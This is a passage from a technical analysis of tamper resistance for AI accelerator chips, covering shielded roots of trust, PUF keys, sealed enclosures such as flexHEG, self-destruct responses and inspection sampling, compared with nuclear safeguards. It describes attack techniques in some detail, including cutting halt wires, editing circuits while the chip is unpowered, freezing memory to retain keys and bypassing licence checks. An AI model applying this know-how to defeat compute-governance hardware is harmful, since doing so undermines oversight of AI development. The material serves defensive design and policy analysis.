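An accelerator's one advantage is that its size helps conceal the security circuit. A small chip may need a shield and a confusing layout to do this, whereas Anderson observes that the same logic in a large chip can be hidden among billions of other transistors. That would delay a casual attacker, but a state has to find the circuit only once per chip model.

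### Is a protected root of trust enough?

Shielding takes up much less of the die if it covers only the root of trust. A region of 1 mm² is about 0.12% of an H100's die. Even the dense grid that Covic and colleagues proposed would need only about 1,600 vias there, with a total area of 0.16 mm². Designers could also fit closely spaced light sensors and a probe detector on the key bus. This would be a sensible way to protect an attestation key, which never has to leave the region.

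Licence enforcement and usage counting both depend on signals that travel outside the shield. The root of trust can verify a signature behind a perfect shield, but if it then sends a halt signal across the chip, an attacker can cut the wire outside the shield. An attacker can also block usage signals before they reach the protected counter. The counter will then record that the chip has done no work, and the root of trust will sign that false count with a genuine key.

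A changing, authenticated message would be harder to replace than a steady signal, but the receiving circuit still has to convert it into a signal to run or stop, which can again be carried on a single wire. Distributed security blocks do this in thousands of places, most of them outside any affordable shield. Protecting a small root of trust is therefore enough to keep secrets safe, but it can't by itself ensure that the rest of the chip runs only when authorised.

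### When the power is off

Every sensor described so far needs power to raise an alarm. An attacker can edit a chip with the power off, so the sensors cannot respond until he switches it on again. By then he may have repaired the shield or disabled the detector.

Miki and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for the attacks they address. Reading a key from electrical noise or causing a fault with a laser requires a running chip, and their detector will find a broken wire when the power returns. But an attacker can finish a circuit edit before the chip starts. Miki and colleagues recognise that someone could disable the detector while the chip was off, and propose testing the detector at each start and placing it under the shield.

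A start-up test helps against a crude attack, but an attacker who can rewire the chip can hold the test's output signal at "passed". Adding another test to check the first does not solve this, because nothing verifies the output of the last test in the chain.

The chip's response to detected tampering needs the same scrutiny as the sensor. Overwriting the keys on a smartcard makes the card useless, but an accelerator that checks licences with a public key could erase every secret it held and still compute. It could instead burn an antifuse that permanently disables it, but an attacker could disconnect the high-voltage supply that burns the antifuse. Covic and colleagues similarly say that an attacker with a FIB can disable self-destruct mechanisms.

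Erasing an attestation key would still help against covert cheating. A chip could do this even in antifuse memory, by setting every bit of the key to 1. The owner would keep a working processor but could no longer answer the regulator, and an inspector could ask why. The sensors need a battery to provide continuous protection, and a battery is easier to fit in a sealed enclosure than on a die.

Burying wires under working ones avoids part of the problem because it doesn't need an alarm. If an edit cuts a covering wire, the chip becomes faulty even if it had no power at the time. For this to work, the covering wires must carry signals the chip needs, and the attacker must not be able to repair them easily.

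### Keys that tampering destroys

A physical unclonable function (PUF) can provide another response that needs no power if its output depends on the material an attacker has to damage. In 2000 Oliver and Fritz Kömmerling proposed mixing metal fibres into a chip's packaging and encrypting the chip's contents with a key derived from the package's measured properties. Drilling through the package would change the fibres, so the chip could no longer recover the key when it next started.

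An SRAM PUF gives much weaker protection against tampering, because a careful edit outside its small group of memory cells can leave the key intact. An attacker may also be able to read the cells themselves. In *Invasive PUF Analysis* (2013), Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues investigated heating transistors with a laser from the back of the chip and measuring the small voltages that result. Each degree of heating produces at least 20 times as much voltage in silicon as in metal.

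A running chip still exposes the key, so Anderson sees the benefit of a PUF as limiting what an opponent gains by copying the stored data. The opponent must still probe the key from the bus or extract it through faults. This helps protect an attestation key but doesn't stop anyone from changing a licence decision.

A package-based key could give more protection if the accelerator needed it to decrypt its startup firmware. An attacker who broke the package would then have to supply decrypted firmware and edit the chip to accept it. If every chip used the same firmware version, he could read it from one running sample, but he would still have to edit each chip. To protect against an attack from the back, the fibres would have to lie between the die and the heat sink, let enough heat through, and give the same key whether the processor was cold or at full load.

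## Sealed enclosures and inspection

A sensor on the die can't respond to an attack while the chip is off. A sealed enclosure has room for a battery, so its sensors can keep working while the chip is unplugged in a warehouse or on an attacker's bench. Banks have kept cryptographic keys in such enclosures for decades, which has given attackers a long time to try to open them.

### From lid switches to the IBM 4758

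Banks kept the cryptographic keys used for customers' PINs in hardware security modules, small computers in strong metal cases, to protect the keys from their own staff as well as from thieves. Early modules stored the keys in static RAM and ran the RAM's power supply through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys.

An attacker could cut through the side of the case, so makers added light cells and tilt switches. Maintenance engineers were harder to stop because, as Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance*, an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Makers later moved the batteries and other serviceable parts outside the core, which was set in hard epoxy, but a patient attacker could scrape the epoxy away and probe a chip.

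Better modules had a barrier that could detect an attack. In the mid-1980s IBM wound fine wire around a device, embedded the wire in epoxy and connected it to a circuit that erased the keys if the wire broke. An attacker could expose the wire by slow sandblasting without breaking it, then bridge it. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose the live chip in a Vasco security token, which showed that wires in epoxy were still vulnerable to good laboratory technique.

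The IBM 4758, the leading commercial cryptographic processor of the early 2000s, had a much better barrier. Four overlapping zigzag conductors ran through a sheet of urethane, and a chemically similar material surrounded the sheet, so an attacker cutting into the module had trouble finding the conductors. Aluminium shielding inside the sheet blocked radio signals that might leak information about the keys.

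The 4758 was the first commercial product to reach level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Level 4 is a large step up from level 3 because IBM engineers had proposed six levels, and the government adopted the first three and made the sixth its level 4. Experts often found level 3 devices easy to attack.

Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never found an attack on its hardware. Anderson and Mike Bond did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it. Without touching the enclosure, a programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the module reveal PINs or keys.

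According to *Part II*, a technical report on securing AI hardware (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), IBM and another American company, Private Machines, were together selling four level 4 devices by April 2025. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. That is a good record against academics and criminals, but weaker evidence of security against states, which have little reason to publish a successful attack.

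### Attacks on the key memory

Cutting the power is not enough to erase a key. One security module had stored the same master keys for years, which left a permanent imprint on its memory. About 90% of the relevant bits returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover the keys. A module can avoid this by regularly inverting the bits it stores.

Cold also helps static RAM retain data without power. Below about −20 °C, it can hold its contents for several seconds, and at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, for minutes. An attacker could freeze the module, cut its power, break through the barrier and move the memory chips to a test rig. Better modules therefore treat extreme cold as an attack.

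An aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, so ordinary air freight isn't safe for a module that erases itself when frozen. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that didn't work when they arrived.

### Covers that generate the key

A battery-free cover is a physical unclonable function (PUF), like the fibre-filled package the Kömmerlings proposed in 2000. The module derives its key from the cover each time it starts, so cutting the cover destroys the key even when the power is off.

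In 2018 Vincent Immler and colleagues in Germany described a battery-free cover made with ordinary flexible circuit-board technology. A circuit under the cover checks a fine mesh of electrodes for breaks and shorts, measures the capacitances between them and turns the measurements into a key. The researchers reported measurements from 115 covers, along with physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for protection comparable to FIPS level 3, so their results don't show that a battery-free cover can match the 4758.

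Like other PUFs, such a cover leaves the key exposed while the device is running. Petrie and Aarne also point out that deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack on a running device may succeed before the next measurement. A designer could reduce this problem by adding active sensors that run whenever the device has power.

Larger enclosures could use radio waves to detect intrusion. A transmitter fills a metal case with the waves, and a receiver detects when a foreign object changes how they travel. Paul Staat and colleagues reported in 2022 that their system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick when they pushed it 16 mm into the case under ideal conditions. Petrie and Aarne caution that the published tests used metal probes. A probe made of another material might disturb the waves less.

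### A sealed accelerator

The main proposal for applying these methods to AI chips is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. In this design, a guarantee processor monitors the accelerator and checks that it follows agreed rules. A secure enclosure surrounds both, along with the accelerator's memory and other components.

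The guarantee processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world. It could inspect incoming instructions, encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about the work and block work that broke the rules. An owner could still defeat it by cutting the right wire, but would have to get through the enclosure first. Ansari considers this design easier to harden than thousands of separate security blocks, but warns that it creates a single point of failure.

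If the enclosure detects an intrusion, it wipes the secrets of both chips. It can also be set to disable the accelerator permanently. The detection and response circuits are separate from the guarantee processor, so an attacker who takes control of that processor remotely cannot use it to destroy a data centre's chips.

A separate guarantee processor is easier to audit than one built into a proprietary accelerator. But someone who stole accelerators before the factory sealed them would have unrestricted chips. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) suggests pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one guarantee processor, so that the accelerator can't run without that processor.

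The designer also has to choose how much to put in one enclosure.

| What one enclosure contains | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | The manufacturer can seal it early in the supply chain | Heat has to pass through a very thin barrier |
| One accelerator board | Technicians can swap a faulty board as they do now | The enclosure has to fit each model closely |
| A server or rack | It is quicker to design, and more of the fast links stay inside | One breach exposes many accelerators |

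### Getting heat out and data through

The 4758 handled PINs and needed little cooling, whereas NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. If the enclosure wall lies between the chip and its cooler, all that heat has to pass through the wall.

The interim report includes a rough calculation for a 700-watt accelerator with a die of 820 mm². With the outside held at 20 °C, a copper wall 2 cm thick would bring the die to an acceptable 62 °C. The calculation leaves out the joints between materials, and a solid block of copper can't detect an intrusion. A sensing sheet like the 4758's is mostly plastic, which conducts heat roughly 2,000 times worse than copper. At the same heat flow, a plastic layer 0.1 mm thick would make the die more than 400 °C hotter. Spreading the heat over a larger area would help, but the membrane that protected the 4758 can't be placed directly on an accelerator.

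Designers can put the cooler inside the enclosure instead. Air could then flow through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, and radio sensing could detect changes in the foam. In a liquid-cooled system, pipes could pass through the wall, or a sealed inner loop could transfer its heat to an outer loop at the boundary. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some such design would probably work, but that specific designs still needed thermal calculations.

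Data also has to cross the boundary, and the guarantee processor has to encrypt it so that an attacker can't read or alter it outside. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much of an H100's computing power this encryption would take.

| Connection | Data per second | Share of computing power needed to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator to its own memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Accelerator to other accelerators (NVLink) | 900 GB | 3% |
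| Accelerator to the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB | 0.5% |

Dedicated encryption circuits might do better than these order-of-magnitude figures. Still, the memory clearly belongs inside the enclosure.

Petrie and Aarne favour building the guarantee processor into the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the data-centre network. Another manufacturer can supply the controller, and current models can encrypt up to 100 GB a second. That is enough for most network traffic but only a ninth of what NVLink carries, and NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the controller. The enclosure would therefore have to contain every accelerator that NVLink joins, or NVLink would need its own encryption.

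### Repairs and false alarms

Larger enclosures make repairs harder. If 5% of accelerators fail each year, a sealed server with eight of them has a 34% chance of at least one failure in a year, and a rack of 72 has a 97% chance. Repairs would give the owner, who is the attacker in this case, a regular excuse to open the rack and have its own maintenance engineer reach the hardware.

The alternative is to include spare accelerators and never open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit NVIDIA's 72-accelerator racks, where the accelerators connect through central switches. It would be harder with Google's TPUs, which pass data from neighbour to neighbour, so a failed chip obstructs the data passing around it.

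False alarms also cost more in a large enclosure. If the response destroys the hardware, one false alarm in a rack of 72 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost almost $2.2 million. Accelerators heat up and cool down far more than bank modules do, which makes it harder to set the sensors' thresholds. The interim report's design would also trigger the tamper response if the battery failed after the main power had gone, because an attacker could otherwise disable the sensors by draining the battery. An accelerator left in a warehouse until its battery ran out could therefore destroy itself.

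### Cost and readiness

There seems to be no published price for a secure enclosure around a data-centre accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate extra costs of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation and 20% with high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, those budgets would be $300–600, $1,500 and $6,000 respectively, though a real enclosure could cost more.

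Petrie and Aarne expect it to take 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing tamper-evident methods to accelerators, with usable results in one to three years. They estimate that the whole programme, including the guarantee processor and the software that checks rules, would cost $10 million to $100 million. These estimates don't cover an enclosure that could stop a state from openly attacking its own chips. They would make that a separate project, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

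Early prototypes test parts of the idea. The interim report describes a proof of concept that would cost less than $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, and was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Another prototype measures an accelerator's power use. At least one start-up advertises an enclosure that it says prevents nanometre-scale changes to AI chips.

In April 2026 Ansari classed flexHEG as "requires R&D", along with purpose-built usage meters. Petrie and Aarne had wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. Adding an enclosure to existing accelerators would be the quickest route. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers instead built the protection into new accelerators, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier AI development.

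In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne wrote that states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate. As with circuit edits, that cost would depend heavily on how many accelerators the owner ruined in the process.

### When erasing a key stops a chip

Erasing a key stops an accelerator only if the accelerator can't run without it.

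| What the enclosure erases | What the chip loses | How the owner might still run it |
|---|---|---|
| The attestation key | Its ability to prove its identity | He doesn't need to do anything |
| A key that decrypts firmware shared by all chips | Its copy of the firmware | He obtains the firmware once and makes each chip accept it |
| A key that decrypts settings unique to the chip | Its tuned settings | He works out new settings for each chip |

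Encrypting firmware gives limited protection when every chip runs the same copy. Petrie and Aarne warn that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak that copy. Giving each chip a unique key doesn't help if all the keys decrypt the same file.

Settings unique to each chip are harder to steal in bulk. Manufacturers tune some circuits after production to correct for small differences between chips, and they could encrypt the resulting settings. An owner who opened the chips would then have to retune each one. A leaked tuning procedure would make this much easier, though, and rough tuning might be enough if the owner accepted a slightly slower chip.

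### Hardware that disables itself

A chip that mustn't run after tampering therefore needs a response that damages it. Petrie and Aarne describe three such responses. Capacitors that charge during normal use could send a destructive voltage through the chip. A material on the chip's surface could react and burn it. The chip could also contain thousands or millions of antifuses that, once set, stop the surrounding circuits from working.

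The first two could be added without redesigning the accelerator, but the antifuses would have to be part of its design. Setting an antifuse might disable a multiplication circuit, and nearby capacitors could supply the energy even after the power failed. An owner who opened the enclosure too late would have to repair the chip in thousands of places, and would be as unlikely to succeed as an attacker who has to make thousands of circuit edits. Petrie and colleagues left open whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly.

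*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a talk at the Security BSides Las Vegas conference in August 2025, reported tests of small explosive charges on an NVIDIA P100, an accelerator from 2016. Of the eight set-ups, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, two failed to destroy it, and one had an unclear result.

The results don't support the speaker's claim that the approach is reliable and suitable for immediate deployment. The set-ups differed, so the failures partly reflect a search for one that worked, but the tests don't show how often the best one would succeed. They also covered only the destruction, leaving for later how to connect it to a tamper sensor, contain the blast and make the product legal to ship without special handling. A data-centre operator would have good reason to prefer antifuses.

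### How many chips to inspect

A tamper-evident enclosure can use simpler hardware because it doesn't need to destroy anything and may not need a battery, but someone has to inspect it in person.

Suppose the owner has opened a fraction f of his chips, and inspectors pick n chips at random from a large fleet. Each chip they pick has a probability of 1 − f of being unopened, so the chance of picking at least one opened chip is 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. If the owner has opened 1% of his chips, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of picking an opened one. If each check recognises only half of the opened chips, the formula uses 0.5% instead of 1%, and the inspectors need to check about 600 chips for a 95% chance of detecting one.

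| Share of chips opened | Every check works | Half work | One in ten works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 | 29,956 |

The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95% chance of detection. Fleet size hardly affects this number unless inspectors sample a large part of the fleet. Detection is also easier because the owner needs to open thousands of chips. If he has 100,000 and opens 10,000, inspectors will probably catch him within a few hundred inspections, even with a fairly poor check.

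The formula assumes that misses are independent across chips, but they may have a common cause. Suppose a test always detects one method of opening a chip and never detects another, and the owner is equally likely to use either one on all its chips. The chance of detection then never exceeds 50%, however many chips the inspectors examine. They should therefore use different tests on each chip rather than repeat one test on more chips.

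The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of untouched chips, an honest owner has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 inspections. A suspicious result should lead to a second, more reliable test before anyone accuses a state of cheating.

Inspectors who check 25 chips a month need a year to check 300. If the owner has opened 1% of the chips, they have a 53% chance of finding an opened chip in the first three months. A training run shorter than that could be over before they found anything.

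### What an inspector can look for

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras | Someone opened the case or removed a board | A seal that the owner has copied or restored |
| X-ray of the board | Added components and changed connections | Changes to the wires on the die |
| Microscope view of the die's back | A trench, a filled hole or thinned silicon | Damage the owner has hidden by refinishing the surface |
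| Cryptographic challenge | A chip that has lost its enclosure key | A chip that has kept its key |
| A deliberately invalid licence | A check that accepts anything | A bypass the owner can switch off |
| Taking the chip apart | Altered wiring in the part examined | Changes elsewhere on the die |

Seals and cameras are the easiest measures to introduce, because data centres already have cameras and nuclear inspectors have long used seals. Attackers reportedly broke some Cold War seals, but Petrie and Aarne think it would be difficult to break seals across a large share of a data centre unnoticed, especially if inspectors combined several kinds.

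X-rays can show connections inside a circuit board and components hidden between its layers. *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2025) states that features on a board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip. An ordinary board inspection therefore cannot show a cut wire 15 nm wide. The X-ray methods that can resolve such wires are still far too slow to search a whole die.

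Harrison and colleagues found few studies that measured how well tamper detection works against realistic attacks on boards. Most researchers choose their own test cases, which makes methods hard to compare. Inspectors also need a trusted sample or earlier images for comparison, because untampered components vary in size, texture and markings. The "half" in the inspection formula is therefore an assumed detection rate rather than a measured one.

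Inspecting the back of the die is a more promising way to detect a circuit edit, because the owner has to dig through it to make the edit. A trench 0.1 mm wide is easy to see under a microscope, even if a cut wire at the bottom isn't. However, removing the heat sink to inspect the die takes time and risks damaging the chip. Inspectors could record the thickness and surface of each die before it goes into service, so that an owner who later repaired the trench would have to match the record.

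Inspectors can also test a licence check more cheaply by giving the chip a licence with a bad signature. An untouched chip should refuse it, while a chip whose decision wire is fixed at "valid" will accept it. The inspectors would need to run this test on their own equipment, because the owner's server could fake the refusal. An owner who knew about the test might add a way to switch the bypass off, but that would make each edit more complicated.

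The most reliable test destroys the chip. Destroying 300 accelerators worth $30,000 each would cost $9 million, or 0.3% of the value of a fleet of 100,000. At the imaging speed assumed earlier, photographing 30 layers of a 1 mm² security region takes about three and a half hours per chip, or 44 days of microscope time for all 300. Inspectors would also have to remove the layers and obtain the manufacturer's layout. They could still miss a change elsewhere on the die to the wire that carries the halt signal, so they would do better to trace that wire's whole path.

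Ansari rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", which is fair for visits to data centres because they need no new technology. Ansari also cites a four-level scheme for auditing AI developers whose top level includes short-notice visits and destructive hardware tests. The scheme's proposers judged its highest levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

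The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its inspectors compare a state's records with what they find on site, and also use remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Ansari's case for tamper evidence follows this model.

The comparison works well for a state that has declared its chips, admits inspectors and wants to appear compliant. Inspecting a fairly small random sample then puts any large secret campaign of physical attacks at risk of detection. Chips are in one way easier to account for than nuclear material, because each can carry a unique identity and inspectors can ask to see a particular one. The state would have to explain any missing chip.

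However, an edited chip is harder to recognise than a missing one. Instruments can detect radiation from nuclear material, and environmental samples can show traces of undeclared nuclear work, but a severed wire in a chip leaves no such trace outside the package.

Random sampling also can't detect chips that aren't on the list. If a state declares 100,000 accelerators and runs 10,000 smuggled ones elsewhere, it can leave every declared chip untouched and pass every inspection. Iraq used undeclared sites for its secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991, while inspectors checked the material it had declared. Inspectors of AI hardware would need manufacturers' sales records and some way of finding hidden data centres. Electricity use and infrared images can help, but Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

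Inspectors also depend on the state's consent. Even an honest owner might refuse access on grounds of military secrecy or commercial confidentiality. An agreement could treat a refusal or a long delay as a failed inspection. This would give the other parties a reason to act, but they still wouldn't know what had happened to the chips.

Open breakout is the hardest case. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Other states had nearly four years' warning but didn't prevent the test.

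The warning before an AI breakout could be much shorter. A state that had already secretly unlocked its chips could use them the day the inspectors left. If it started only then, its laboratories might need months to edit 10,000 chips, even with ten instruments and a large staff. The other parties could use that time to impose sanctions, negotiate or stop issuing licences. But a broken seal can't stop a chip from running, so a guarantee that has to survive open breakout needs hardware that disables itself before the owner can reach the circuits that enforce the licence.
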